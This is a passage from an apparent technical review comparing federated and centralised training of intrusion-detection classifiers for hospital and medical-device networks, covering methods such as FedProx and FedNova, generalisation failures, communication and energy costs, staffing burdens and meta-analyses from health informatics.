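FedProx, a variant of federated averaging, discourages each site's model from moving far from the shared one. Each site minimises

its usual error + (μ / 2) · ‖w − w_shared‖²,

where the last factor is the squared distance between the site's parameters and the shared ones, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-hospital example, suppose the shared value is 0.35 and the hospitals would move to 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. A penalty that halves their movements gives 0.275, 0.625 and 0.675. The weighted average is still 0.35, so the penalty keeps the models close enough to average but does not give the small hospitals more influence.

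In the extreme test by Gad and colleagues, FedProx raised accuracy from 28.9% to 71.9% at the strongest penalty they tried and to 58.5% at the weakest. The penalty values in their set-up are ten times those in their results, so other teams cannot tell which to use. SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects each site's training steps for the bias of its local data, reached only 18.8%. In the test with evenly spread data, SCAFFOLD's error score stayed at zero, and the researchers suspected a fault.

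FedNova corrects for unequal amounts of training by dividing each site's update by the number of steps the site ran, then weighting it by dataset size. In the earlier example, this would cut the large hospital's influence from 64 times that of a small one to the intended eight times.

*Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks* compares the methods on three datasets that include no medical devices. The table gives macro-F1 in percent for the better of the paper's two model types.

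| Training data | Sites | Federated averaging | FedProx | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset | 6, uneven | 95.0 | 95.7 | 96.5 |
| CICIoT2023 | 10, uneven | 93.2 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| TII-SSRC-23 | 5, nearly even | 90.0 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| All three | 3, one dataset each | 89.9 | 90.9 | 91.7 |

The gains were one to three points, and the largest came on the nearly even data, where these corrections should matter least. The researchers also state that FedNova gave almost the same results as federated averaging in the single-dataset tests, which conflicts with their figures. Part of the difference may be due to chance.

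### Adaptive steps at the server

An adaptive server optimiser adjusts the average change in the sites' models separately for each parameter before applying it to the shared model. It usually takes smaller steps for parameters whose past changes were large.

In the master's thesis *Federated Learning-based Intrusion Detection for Cyberattack Detection in Healthcare IoMT Networks* (Tallinn University of Technology), Kirch (2026) tested several such optimisers on two medical-device datasets distributed unevenly across sites. The table gives F1 after the final round, weighted by class size.

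| Dataset | Task | Federated averaging | FedOpt | FedAdagrad | FedAdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoMT-TrafficData | Attack or normal | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.989 |
| CICIoMT2024 | Attack or normal | 0.948 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.561 |
| IoMT-TrafficData | Type of attack | 0.832 | 0.888 | 0.854 | 0.678 |
| CICIoMT2024 | Type of attack | 0.630 | 0.657 | 0.768 | 0.638 |

Kirch concludes that adaptive optimisers outperform federated averaging on uneven data. The final-round figures support this only for identifying the type of attack. For deciding whether an event is an attack, the gain is 0.002 on one dataset, and no optimiser beats federated averaging on the other. Kirch reports an F1 of 0.973 for FedOpt on CICIoMT2024, but its final F1 is 0.928, so the higher figure probably comes from an earlier round. Federated averaging did better than the adaptive optimisers on evenly spread data.

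The choice of optimiser is a risk, since FedAdam lost 39 points of F1 on one task. None of the optimisers makes up for a lack of examples. Even FedAdagrad, the best method for identifying attack types in CICIoMT2024, had trouble recognising ARP spoofing (forged address announcements) because every site had very few examples of it.

### Sharing only part of the model

Hospitals can also share some layers of a neural network and keep others local. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Deep Learning for Robust Anomaly Detection in Distributed Security Sensing*, the sites jointly train an encoder, which turns raw measurements into general patterns. Each site keeps its own adaptation layer and a detection head, which makes the final decision. The head contains the final bias term, so each site's alarm level can match its own attack rate.

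*Federated transfer learning for rare attack class detection in network intrusion detection* gives an example of the gap such designs try to close. With six sites and data from industrial devices, the centralised model had a recall of 80.0% and an F1 of 82.9%, while federated averaging had 76.1% and 78.3%. The paper's own method, which averages the shared layers but keeps the last ones local, reportedly did better than both.

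Azad and Atkison (2026), in *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection*, combined local models with several tiers of servers and reached a micro-F1 of 0.991 on CICIDS2017, an office-network dataset. Micro-F1 weights every event equally, and about 80% of this dataset is normal traffic, so the score is a poor measure of how well the system detects rare attacks.

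The review *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* cites the largest reported gain, with personalised models reaching an F1 above 98% on previously unseen attack classes, against about 50% for federated averaging and FedProx. "Unseen" may mean only that the attack was new to one site while others had examples of it. The review also cites a test in which federated averaging with compromised devices classified 94.4% of normal traffic correctly but only 23.2% of attacks.

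A local head needs local examples, so personalisation helps least at hospitals with no recorded attacks.

### Using a model on an unfamiliar network

Hospitals may also want to install a classifier they did not help train. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests how well models trained on one dataset work on another, using CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018, which come from the same institute and were created with largely the same attack tools. Recall on the unfamiliar dataset was 0.683 for a random forest and 0.367 for AdaBoost, another method that combines simple classifiers. *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that a random forest was the best model within each of two other datasets, but its performance dropped sharply when it was trained on either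 one and tested on the other. The two datasets had only seven inputs in common, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset and tested them unchanged on Gotham, a set of device traffic with 10.6% attacks, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, an industrial dataset with 7.3%. F1 was about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset, 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Flagging every event would score 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, so all four models did worse than that on the industrial data.

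The models had learned a shortcut based on destination ports. Traffic without a destination port made up 40.5% of attack traffic in the training data, but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL-IIoT-2021. The absence of a port was the decision tree's most influential input. Hakim and colleagues had already replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories to prevent such shortcuts, but the models relied on the categories instead. A hospital classifier could likewise rely on any feature peculiar to the hospitals whose data trained it.

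Labelled examples from the new network helped some models. The decision tree's F1 on Gotham rose from 0.170 to 0.638, but only after it received 14,805 local examples. A small recurrent network reached 0.585 with 2,961 examples, then fell to 0.429 with 14,805. Of the other two models, one barely improved and the other did not improve. The results are not fully comparable, because the researchers retrained the tree on the old and new data together but the neural networks on the new data only.

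### Does pooling help with new networks and new attacks?

Training on more networks helps when the target network is among them. In *Dataset-centric evaluation of federated intrusion detection models in IoT networks*, models trained on one dataset lost up to 30 points of macro-F1 on another, while a federated model trained on all three scored 88% to 90% on each. But every network used to test the federated model had also supplied training data. The study did not train on two datasets and test on the third, the closest equivalent to a hospital outside the federation. These results also give no reason to prefer pooling, because the federated model achieved them without pooled data.

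In *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System*, Jameel, Ghosh and El Gamal (2025) tested whether a model trained on one kind of attack could detect another, unseen kind, using 11 kinds from CICIDS2017. Centralised training reached a balanced accuracy of at least 70% on 13 of the 110 possible pairs, and federated training did so on 5.

The gap almost closed when the researchers repeated attack records until these made up half of each training set, and averaged every three successive records. The federated count rose to 31 pairs and the centralised count to 32, so preparing the data mattered far more than where training took place. When each site could also keep blocks of its own model, average accuracy on its own attack type rose from 97.2% to 99.6%, but the number of pairs fell to 30.

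Each "centralised" model in this comparison trained on all the normal traffic but only one kind of attack. Real pooling would combine all 11 kinds, so the comparison does not show what a pooled model could do. In the federated version, an attack that was new to one site was in another site's training data, so neither arrangement was tested on an attack that no participant had seen.

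## Which approach scales better?

Si-ahmed and colleagues argue that distributed training scales better because a central node becomes a bottleneck as data volumes grow, and exchanging model weights saves bandwidth. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, drew on three years of building a health data network across nine institutions in five Nordic and Baltic countries. They found that work one engineer could do in a centralised system took several coordinated teams in their network. These claims are compatible, since the first is about traffic and computing and the second is about staff.

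### Network traffic for one site

In centralised training, a site sends its training records once, which takes D bytes, and later sends only new records. In federated learning, it uploads and downloads a model of S bytes in each of R rounds, a total of 2SR bytes. Federated learning therefore uses less traffic when D is greater than 2SR. A site that runs its own copy of a centrally trained model also downloads that model once, but this rarely changes which approach uses less traffic.

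WUSTL-EHMS-2020 is a download of about 4 MB, according to WUSTL, so each of five equal sites would hold about 0.8 MB. In the test by Almohammadi and colleagues, each site uploaded a tree model of 80 kB. The 2SR formula does not apply to trees, because the server keeps every site's trees. The combined detector is about 400 kB, so each site uploads and downloads roughly 480 kB in total. That is less than 0.8 MB but more than the 321 kB that the researchers give for a site's raw training records, which apparently counts only the inputs the model used. All of these amounts are smaller than a typical phone photo.

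With a large neural network, however, distributed training transfers more data than centralised training. If the model is 40 MB and training takes 50 rounds, each site transfers 2 × 40 × 50 = 4,000 MB, compared with 0.8 MB if it sent its records to a central server.

A record in this dataset takes up about 242 bytes, so the formula also gives the number of records at which the two approaches use equal traffic. Besides the 40 MB example, the table includes two published models. *FD-IDS* is a small neural network for detecting attacks on networked devices, and *An Efficient Privacy-preserving Intrusion Detection Scheme for UAV Swarm Networks* (2025) describes a detector for groups of drones. The 50 rounds for *FD-IDS* are an assumption.

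| Model | Size | Rounds | Traffic per site | Records that would use the same traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Almohammadi and colleagues | under 0.3 kB | about 48 | under 30 kB | about 120 |
| *FD-IDS* | 80 kB | 50 | 8 MB | 33,000 |
| Drone detector | 3.45 MB | 50 | 345 MB | 1.4 million |
| Large neural network | 40 MB | 50 | 4 GB | 16.5 million |

The trees took two communication steps. The logistic regression needed far more rounds but transferred much less data, because it has fewer than 40 parameters.

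Federated learning compares better on data transfer as new data accumulate. A hospital that logs a million connections a day, at 242 bytes each, would send a central server 7.3 GB a month, more than the 4 GB needed to retrain the large network monthly with federated learning. But a central server does not need every record. If the hospital sent all its attacks and one in ten normal events, it would send about 0.7 GB a month, and centralised training would again transfer less data.

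Federated learning scales far better than streaming raw packets to a central defence. In *Mitigating request flooding attack in named data networking using federated learning*, the central defence received more than 2.1 MB per second from each node, while a standard federated model used 4.8 MB in each direction per round. Fifty rounds would use less traffic than four minutes of streaming.

Hospital networks can usually handle the data transfers for either centralised or distributed training. Sending 4 GB over a 100-megabit connection takes about five and a half minutes. The difference in traffic matters more for devices that send data over slow or battery-powered radio links.

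### Fewer rounds, more computing

A site can cut its traffic by training longer between exchanges. Si-ahmed and colleagues tested this with the data spread evenly across sites. The table also gives the total number of passes through the data, which is the number of rounds times the passes per round.

| Passes per round | ToN-IoT: rounds | ToN-IoT: total passes | WUSTL-EHMS-2020: rounds | WUSTL-EHMS-2020: total passes |
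|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 15 | 30 | 7 | 14 |
| 5 | 11 | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 3 | 24 |

On ToN-IoT, going from one local pass per round to eight cut traffic by 83% and left the F1 score almost unchanged, but each site did 37% more computing. Two passes per round reduced both traffic and computing compared with one. These are single runs, so small differences may be chance. Hospitals with uneven data have less room to add passes, because longer local training increases drift.

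### Tests on real devices

Chaudhary and Rajasegarar's testbed used Raspberry Pi computers that exchanged data by low-power radio. Three of them acted as routers and trained the 12.6 KB model, while the end devices only sent data. With one exchange an hour for five hours, each router transferred 126 KB, compared with 1.5 MB of raw data for centralised training. The team also describes training every ten minutes, which would raise each router's total to 756 KB, about half the raw data.

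Comparing federated traffic with the raw data favours federated learning, though, because the model learned from one-minute summaries of at most 31 numbers each. At four bytes per number, five hours of summaries come to about 37 KB per router, less than a third of the federated traffic. Computing the summaries on the router and sending only those would have used the least traffic, but the summaries would have left the site.

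Chaudhary and Rajasegarar did not measure time or energy, but other teams have for different tasks. *FedX* (2025) reports results from training models to recognise activities and images on small boards. Training took 0.5 to 77.5 seconds, while sending and receiving the model took 0.01 to 3.44 seconds on a 30-megabit link. Computing takes most of the time on such hardware, so a method that saves rounds by adding local passes may not finish any sooner.

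*FedJam* (2025) trained a detector of radio jamming on four Jetson boards, small computers with a graphics processor. Training took 575 minutes in the boards' 15-watt mode and 451 minutes at full power. At 15 watts, each board would use up to 144 watt-hours, about as much as eight to ten phone batteries hold. With 16 boards sharing the same data, training took 290 minutes at 15 watts and 220 minutes at full power.

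Studies differ on which approach uses less energy in total. *A unified low-carbon cybersecurity framework* reports that training an intrusion detector took 9.15 kWh with federated averaging, 5% more than the 8.72 kWh used in a central cloud. In *Quantifying energy and accuracy trade-offs of federated learning on wearable health devices*, Rupaak S., Khekare and colleagues (2026) found that federated learning used less energy to train a model that classifies signals from wearables, at 3.84 kJ against 5.93 kJ for centralised training. However, their federated model was less accurate (84.9% against 98.8%) and took longer to train (1,066 seconds against 640). The abstract gives this as almost 70 times longer, but it is about 1.7 times.

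### Medical devices are poor places to train

*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (Haider, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical medical device as having 64 to 512 MB of memory and a processor running at 100 to 500 MHz. Rupaak S. and colleagues put the memory of wearables far lower, at 8 to 512 KB. Training in the *FedX* tests used 65 to 2,140 MB, too much for any such wearable and for many of the larger devices.

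Published speeds may not show how fast a detector runs on less powerful devices. Gong and colleagues designed their medical-device detector to be lightweight but tested it only on a data-centre graphics processor, and they warn that its speed on that hardware does not carry over to sensors or gateways.

The gateway that connects the devices to the hospital network is the natural place to train. It normally has mains power, and it carries the traffic of many devices, so it has more examples to learn from than any one device. Haider and colleagues place their models of normal device behaviour on such a gateway, and the medical device only has to send it a compressed update of its state. Si-ahmed and colleagues assign training to patients' smartphones instead.

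Almohammadi and colleagues' tree model is small enough that hardware hardly matters for training. Training took 0.067 seconds per site on a machine with two processor cores, compared with 0.212 seconds for the pooled data. Each site did less computing than the central server, although the five sites together did more. Detection scales less well because each site adds 100 trees to the model. Every event would have to pass through 5,000 trees in a federation of 50 hospitals, compared with 500 in a federation of five.

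### The slowest hospital sets the pace

In ordinary federated averaging, the server waits for every hospital before it starts the next round. If nine hospitals finish in one minute and the tenth needs 20, then 50 rounds take almost 17 hours instead of 50 minutes. With a time limit, the server avoids the wait but treats the slow hospital as a dropout. The server can also ask slow hospitals for fewer passes over their data, or accept their updates late.

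*Navigating real-world challenges* (Schoenpflug, Bagan Benavides and colleagues, 2025) describes a real federation of three sites that analysed images of skin cancer. The sites' graphics processors had 12, 24 and 40 GB of memory, and the slowest site determined how long each experiment took. Training a model to outline tumours took 4 days with one local pass per round, 10.3 days with five and 25.2 days with 20. The longer runs gave better models, with F1 scores of 0.55, 0.67 and 0.75 respectively. Security logs are much smaller than tissue images, so a security classifier would train far faster, but the gap between the fastest and slowest hospital would remain.

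### Staff, approvals and patches

Labour is the requirement that grows most reliably with each new hospital. Schoenpflug and colleagues needed several weeks to choose hardware and decide where to place it on the networks. Peltonen and Chomutare also spent weeks on firewall settings. In their experience, every debugging session needs someone with local expertise, and every model update needs a security review. *A Federated Artificial Intelligence Framework for Optimizing Pancreatic Cancer Treatment* (2026) recommends a designated technical expert at each site, but a small hospital may not have one.

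Hospital firewalls cause much of the work of connecting hospitals for distributed training. In *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026), two hospitals could not connect directly, so one uploaded its model to cloud storage and a program at the other downloaded it. The system in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) avoids the problem by having each hospital open the connection, because hospital networks typically allow outgoing connections but block incoming ones.

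Maintenance continues after installation. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study, a platform developer expected that staff would have to visit at least some hospitals in person. If each monthly patch takes four staff hours per installation, including testing and approval, ten hospitals would spend 480 hours a year on the training software, compared with 48 for a single central server. The actual gap is narrower because centralised training also needs software at each hospital to collect and send the logs. Hospitals that run the detector themselves have to patch it under either approach.

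The central team can reduce this work by automatically sending new training code to all sites, as the system with outgoing connections does. This creates the risk noted for Flotilla, that an attacker could send their own code from the server.

Centralised training also requires hospitals to agree on formats, contracts and access, and Peltonen and Chomutare think that centralised systems often worsen problems of governance and trust. Their network analysed clinical text, but hospitals might agree more easily to pool security logs without names or patient readings.

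### Adding more sites

Each hospital that joins a central pool adds records for the server to store and train on, whereas in federated averaging it adds only one more model to each round. With 100 hospitals and a 40 MB model, the server receives 4 GB per round, which takes about half a minute on a one-gigabit connection. Secure aggregation would add a little more. The server is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck for a group of hospitals.

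Adding sites can still increase the number of training rounds. When Si-ahmed and colleagues divided WUSTL-EHMS-2020 among 2, 4, 8 and 12 sites, training took 15, 16, 24 and 37 rounds. Total traffic is proportional to the number of sites times the number of rounds, so it rose about fifteenfold on the same data. They suggest that training took more rounds because each site had too few records. On two of their three larger datasets, the number of rounds fell sharply as sites were added, and on the third it changed little. A real hospital that joins a federation brings new records, so the larger datasets are the better guide.

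Large federations are rare in practice. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) reports that the German network RACOON has installed its software at 38 university hospitals, but its published federated training covered only six sites. Another project reported a result for 25 centres, but it did so by splitting the data from a single clinical trial, and its live training ran at only two centres. The exception is FeTS, a medical imaging project that trained across 71 sites. It shows that federated learning can reach that size, at least for images, where each site's data are bulky and specialists provide the labels.

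### Slow training does less harm than slow detection

A detector has to classify events as they happen, whereas training can run in the background. Almohammadi and colleagues' combined model took about 4 milliseconds to score a single record. Haider and colleagues estimate that a round trip to a central system takes 60 to 120 milliseconds on a hospital network with limited bandwidth. Either is fast enough to alert staff, but the difference could matter if the system blocks traffic automatically, for instance to stop an altered reading before an insulin pump acts on it. A hospital avoids the round trip by running its own copy of the model.

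Training delays are easier to tolerate. If hospitals retrain once a month, the model in use can be up to 30 days behind the latest attacks, and a training run that takes a day longer adds one day to that delay.

Haider and colleagues disagree when a hospital needs a new model within minutes of a new attack campaign. They consider the 92 to 100 rounds of an earlier system impractical in that case. At two minutes a round, 100 rounds would take more than three hours. But recognising the attack, labelling examples of it and testing the new model before installing it would probably take longer than the training. In the meantime, staff can block the attack with a hand-written rule if it has a recognisable signature.

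## How has health informatics weighed the two approaches?

Most of the evidence in health informatics concerns clinical prediction, not security. Researchers have compared centralised and distributed training on tasks such as finding tumours in scans or predicting which patients will die in hospital. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 8,149 such comparisons in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models to local and centralized*. They included only studies about a specific medical condition, which excluded attack detectors.

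### What carries over to security classifiers

In distributed training, a server averages parameters in the same way whether the model classifies tumours or detects attacks, and the sites' models drift apart for the same reasons. The same firewalls and privacy laws also apply. If averaging itself causes a weakness in clinical models, security classifiers trained this way should have it too.

An intruder can vary their traffic until the detector lets it through, or corrupt the training, whereas a tumour does not change its appearance in response to a hospital's software. Clinical comparisons of centralised and distributed training use a fixed set of test records, so they provide no evidence about either kind of attack.

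Attacks are also rarer and change faster than most clinical outcomes. In one depression study discussed below, 26% of the patients had the outcome the model was meant to predict, whereas perhaps one event in 1,000 on a hospital network is an attack. Causes of death change little from year to year, but a detector may encounter an attack that no site has recorded.

Security labels are also less reliable than clinical ones. Hospitals record deaths almost without error, and a second pathologist can re-examine a tissue slide. A log entry may be labelled "normal" only because nobody noticed an attack. Suppose a hospital suffered 100 attacks in a year and its staff noticed 60. A classifier that flags 54 of the noticed attacks and 10 of the others has a measured recall of 54 / 60, or 90%. Its true recall is 64%, and the evaluation wrongly counts the 10 unnoticed attacks it flagged as false alarms.

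A diagnostic model needs scans or medical histories, whereas the network attack detector in the earlier feature test performed almost as well without patient readings. Leaving the detector's data in place therefore protects patients less than doing so for a diagnostic model.

### What 8,149 comparisons found

Diniz and colleagues searched for articles published between January 2012 and March 2024. Two reviewers independently screened each of the 9,943 records left after automatic filtering, and 160 articles qualified. These articles describe 710 distributed models, of which 557 used federated learning and 111 used leaderless training. The rest used other methods, such as combining the predictions of separately trained models by vote. Cancer and COVID-19 account for almost half of the comparisons.

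Each comparison pairs a distributed model with a centralised or local-only one on a single performance measure. The table gives the share of pairs in which the approach named first did better. The Dice score measures how well a model's outline of a tumour or organ overlaps with an expert's, and equals the F1 score calculated over pixels.

| Measure | Centralised beat distributed | Distributed beat local-only |
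|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% (of 1,089) | 83% (of 1,023) |
| Dice score | 78% (of 856) | 72% |
| Precision | 63–69% | 86% (of 440) |
| F1 | 63–69% | 79% |
| Recall | 63–69% | 71% |
| Specificity (normal cases passed) | 54% (of 160) | 76% |
| AUC | 51% (of 1,063) | 82% |

Distributed models ranked patients about as well as centralised ones, since 51% is close to an even split, but they did worse at yes-or-no decisions. Diniz and colleagues suggest that the problem is calibration, meaning that the models' scores are too high or too low for the threshold in use. Robalino-Díaz and colleagues saw an extreme case of this in a security setting, where the federated model matched the centralised one on AUC but missed nearly half the anomalies. A hospital's detector has to raise alarms at some threshold, so accuracy, F1 and recall matter more than AUC. Each hospital can recover part of the loss by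 setting its own threshold.

### How large the differences were

Diniz and colleagues describe the advantage of centralised training as large for accuracy and Dice score and small for AUC. Their effect sizes come from a test on ranks, so they reflect how consistently one approach scores higher, not by how much.

The practical importance of the differences was judged against a minimum score of 0.80 for clinical use. When both models reached 0.80 and the centralised one was ahead, its median lead was only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the measure. But in roughly 6% to 18% of comparisons, the centralised model reached 0.80 and the distributed one did not. The median gap in recall in those cases was 16 percentage points.

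Distributed training improved on local-only models in a similar way. In 12% to 15% of comparisons, the distributed model reached 0.80 and the local one did not. The median gaps in these cases ranged from 7.6 points for AUC to 27 points for recall. Diniz and colleagues think local models overfit to the quirks of one site, such as its scanner settings.

The 0.80 minimum would be a poor test for a security classifier. On WUSTL-EHMS-2020, a model that labels every record as normal meets the minimum for accuracy, but the detectors that Almohammadi and colleagues trained without the columns that give away the label have recall below 0.80.

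### Limits of the count

The 8,149 comparisons are not independent, because one article can supply hundreds of them. The 2021 swarm learning study supplied 1,309, or 16% of the total. When Diniz and colleagues left out the articles with the most comparisons, the shares generally moved by less than ten percentage points. A shift of that size hardly affects a result of 78%, but it could change which approach leads on AUC.

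The reviewers did not assess publication bias, although researchers who propose a new distributed method have an interest in publishing results that favour it. They formally appraised risk of bias only for the 25 most cited articles of certain types. Of the 160 articles, 106 did not mention whether the code was available, which makes their results hard to check. The reviewers also acknowledge that they missed a few eligible papers by mistake.

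### Predicting deaths in hospital

Tahir, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*, combined nine studies that compared federated and centralised models on the same task. The pooled AUC was 0.81 for federated learning (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.85) and 0.82 for centralised training (0.77 to 0.86). Federated models did better in four studies, centralised models were slightly ahead in three, and performance was similar in the other two.

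The two pooled figures are close, but the true values could still differ by a few points. Tahir and colleagues averaged the federated and centralised results separately, instead of averaging the difference within each study. The wide intervals therefore partly reflect how much easier it is to predict death in some groups of patients than in others. A single study contributed 87% of the 1,412,973 patients.

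Tahir and colleagues rated four of the nine studies at high risk of bias, often because the researchers did not explain how they handled missing data. None of the nine reported calibration, for example whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% died. A meta-analysis of AUC alone cannot detect the weakness that Diniz and colleagues found in yes-or-no decisions.

### Why federated wins deserve suspicion

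In the mortality studies, three of the four cases where federated training beat centralised training involved logistic regression. These results are particularly surprising because centralised training finds the parameters with the lowest error on the pooled training records, and federated training can at best find the same ones. A federated model can still perform slightly better on test records by chance, or because less complete training happens to reduce overfitting. A clear advantage suggests that the researchers tuned the two models differently or tested them under different conditions.

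In *Advancing breast, lung and prostate cancer research with federated learning*, Ankolekar, Boie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies and reported that federated learning outperformed centralised models in 15 and matched them in three. The other seven did not meet the review's criteria for rigour.

Those criteria favour federated learning. One requires a study to compare its model with a centralised baseline, but the baseline could be a figure from another publication, where the data may have been prepared differently. The other requires the federated model to match or beat that baseline. A careful study in which the federated model lost would fail the second criterion, so the tally cannot record a win for centralised training.

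The comparison models were not always centralised in the sense used here. Ankolekar and colleagues describe earlier cancer models as "centralised within data silos", which could include a model trained at one hospital. They describe the federated model as outperforming models trained at individual sites in at least five of the studies that met their criteria, but distributed models usually outperform local-only training. Diniz and colleagues compared federated training with local and centralised training separately, and found that centralised training did better on most measures.

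### When federated and centralised training diverge

In *A comprehensive experimental comparison between federated and centralized learning*, Garst, Dekker and Reinders (2025) tested five types of classifier on five datasets, from handwritten digits to heart scans. They trained the federated and centralised models for the same number of passes through the data and repeated each experiment four times. The two approaches performed similarly in most settings, even when sites held different amounts of data or different shares of each class. The exceptions matter because hospitals could face the same conditions.

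One exception concerns the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves at each training step. With ten equal sites, federated logistic regression needed a rate ten times as high to learn as fast as the centralised version, though this rule did not hold for neural networks. Each centralised logistic regression step added up the errors on all the records, while the federated server averaged the sums from the ten sites, which made its step one-tenth as long. Researchers who use the same rate for both models and stop after a fixed number of rounds may mistake slow progress for a worse method.

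Differences in the sites' measuring equipment caused a more serious failure. Garst and colleagues trained models to recognise a form of leukaemia from the activity of 12,709 genes, treating three datasets as separate sites. Two datasets came from microarrays and the third from RNA sequencing, a newer technology whose values are distributed differently. The centralised neural network improved slowly, but the federated one failed. The two performed alike once each site rescaled its data for each gene by subtracting the site's mean and dividing by the site's standard deviation.

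Hospitals with different monitors or network equipment could use the same remedy. Suppose the gap between packets averages 20 milliseconds at one hospital, with a standard deviation of 5, and 200 milliseconds at another, with a standard deviation of 50. A gap of 30 milliseconds at the first is as unusual as a gap of 300 at the second, and both become 2 when each hospital subtracts its own mean and divides by its own standard deviation.

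Local rescaling has a drawback in security that it lacks in genetics. If an intruder is already flooding a hospital's network while staff collect the data for the average, the flood becomes part of that hospital's baseline. A single scale for all sites, such as the one Almohammadi and colleagues used for their federated logistic regression, would still show the hospital as unusual, but it would also make harmless differences in equipment look like signs of attack.

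The third exception was a model that the sites built by taking turns adding trees. It failed when each site had examples of only about half of the ten classes, because each site was correcting trees built for classes missing from its own data. Hospitals that have recorded different attacks could face the same problem. Almohammadi and colleagues avoid it by building trees separately.

Garst and colleagues simulated the federation and did not test calibration, which they name as a question for future work.

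### A near-perfect match in depression research

Federated and centralised results were almost identical in *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* (Saciuk, Wang and colleagues, November 2026). The study covered 7,272 adults in Israel who had started taking antidepressants, and split their records into two simulated sites, Greater Tel Aviv and the rest of the country. The models predicted which patients would need a third line of treatment within two years, and 1,918 did.

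The centralised and federated logistic regressions each kept 24 of 57 candidate predictors, and 23 of those were the same. Their coefficients differed by less than 0.01 on average, and both models had an AUC of 0.646. Recall was 57.4% for the centralised model and 58.6% for the federated one.

The agreement follows largely from the arithmetic. In each round, the sites sent the server totals that describe how the error changes with each coefficient and how sharply it curves. Both are sums over patients, so adding the two sites' totals gives the same figures as the pooled data would. Federated averaging doesn't match pooled training exactly because the sites' models drift apart between rounds. A hospital group using logistic regression could train a security classifier the same way and lose almost no accuracy. The method would need more than one round of communication, whereas pooling needs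 a single upload, and the totals from a small site could reveal something about individual records.

The one predictor that differed between the models probably had a large effect on some patients. The centralised model missed patients of low socioeconomic status 13.3 percentage points more often than those of middle status. The federated model missed them 0.9 points less often. The centralised model had kept socioeconomic status as a predictor, while the federated model had kept age instead. Low status multiplied the odds in the centralised model by 0.79, so a patient who would otherwise score 26%, the alarm threshold, scored about 22% and went unflagged. Saciuk and colleagues treat these subgroup results as exploratory. Even when two detectors have the same AUC, a hospital group could check for a similar effect by measuring each detector's recall at each site.

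Both sites belonged to one health system and used the same record format and coding, so nobody had to reconcile different data. Saciuk and colleagues chose this set-up to test the method alone. Separate hospitals would have to reconcile their data first.

### Were privacy and resilience measured or only asserted?

Fatima and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of intrusion detection for medical devices. In the decentralised learning column of their results table, they credit decentralised or local processing with protecting privacy or confidentiality in 20 of the 32 entries, but give no measurement of how much information leaked in any of them. Some of these entries are for studies of other subjects, such as tuning a neural network with an algorithm inspired by butterflies or linking health sensors by long-range radio. At least ten of the 32 studies are themselves literature reviews, so many of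 the claims are second-hand.

Resilience gets even less attention. A few entries describe a method as tolerating attacks or combining updates robustly, but none reports how well detection worked after a server or hospital failed. Katzef and colleagues ran such a test, but on wireless network data.

Federated research on clinical data has similar gaps. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (2023) covers 89 papers that proposed new methods up to February 2023:

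- 70 exchanged model updates or other data without encryption.
- 27 compared their federated model with a centralised one.
- Six used differential privacy.
- Two checked that a site belonged to the federation before accepting its update.

In the cancer review, only five of 25 papers named a privacy method. More recent work may do a little better, but encryption and noise are only precautions. To measure privacy, researchers have to attack their own system and report how many records they could reconstruct or how often they could tell that a patient was in the training data. Di Gennaro and colleagues did this with their attack on tree models.

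Diniz and colleagues had planned to compare the privacy and resource demands of the models they reviewed, but the articles reported these demands too rarely and too inconsistently. Many papers also used a single fixed noise level, so their results don't show how performance changes with the amount of noise. The reviewers consider 0.001, a common noise level, to be superficial protection with a negligible effect on performance.

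### Federations of real hospitals

Few federated health projects have run across real institutions. In *Federated machine learning in healthcare*, Teo, Jin and colleagues (2024) counted 612 articles up to August 2023 and classed about 32 of them (5.2%) as real-life applications. Most of the others were proofs of concept. The number of projects has probably grown in the more than three years since that count.

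In *Federated Learning in Public Health*, Shah, Ali and colleagues (2025) looked for studies up to June 2025 that used federated learning to prevent disease in whole populations. They screened 4,720 records and included 19 studies. Most of these involved several institutions, but few were directly linked to formal health policy or to deployment in places with limited resources.

The real federations deal with medical questions. The review by Diniz and colleagues includes a lung cancer survival model developed across three countries in 2017 and a COVID-19 screening test that UK hospitals developed on low-cost microcomputers in 2023. The federations in earlier sections worked on tumours, skin cancer, clinical text and readmissions for heart failure. None of these projects trained a security classifier, and the federated attack detectors described earlier ran on simulated sites or laboratory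 testbeds.

One possible reason is that hospitals already have a simpler way to learn from each other's attacks. They can pass on the addresses, file fingerprints and methods that attackers use through groups such as Health-ISAC, an international association for sharing security information in healthcare. This requires no patient data and no shared model. It works poorly for detecting misuse by a hospital's own staff, because a snooping employee leaves no signature that another hospital could look for.

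### Weighing privacy, resilience, accuracy and cost together

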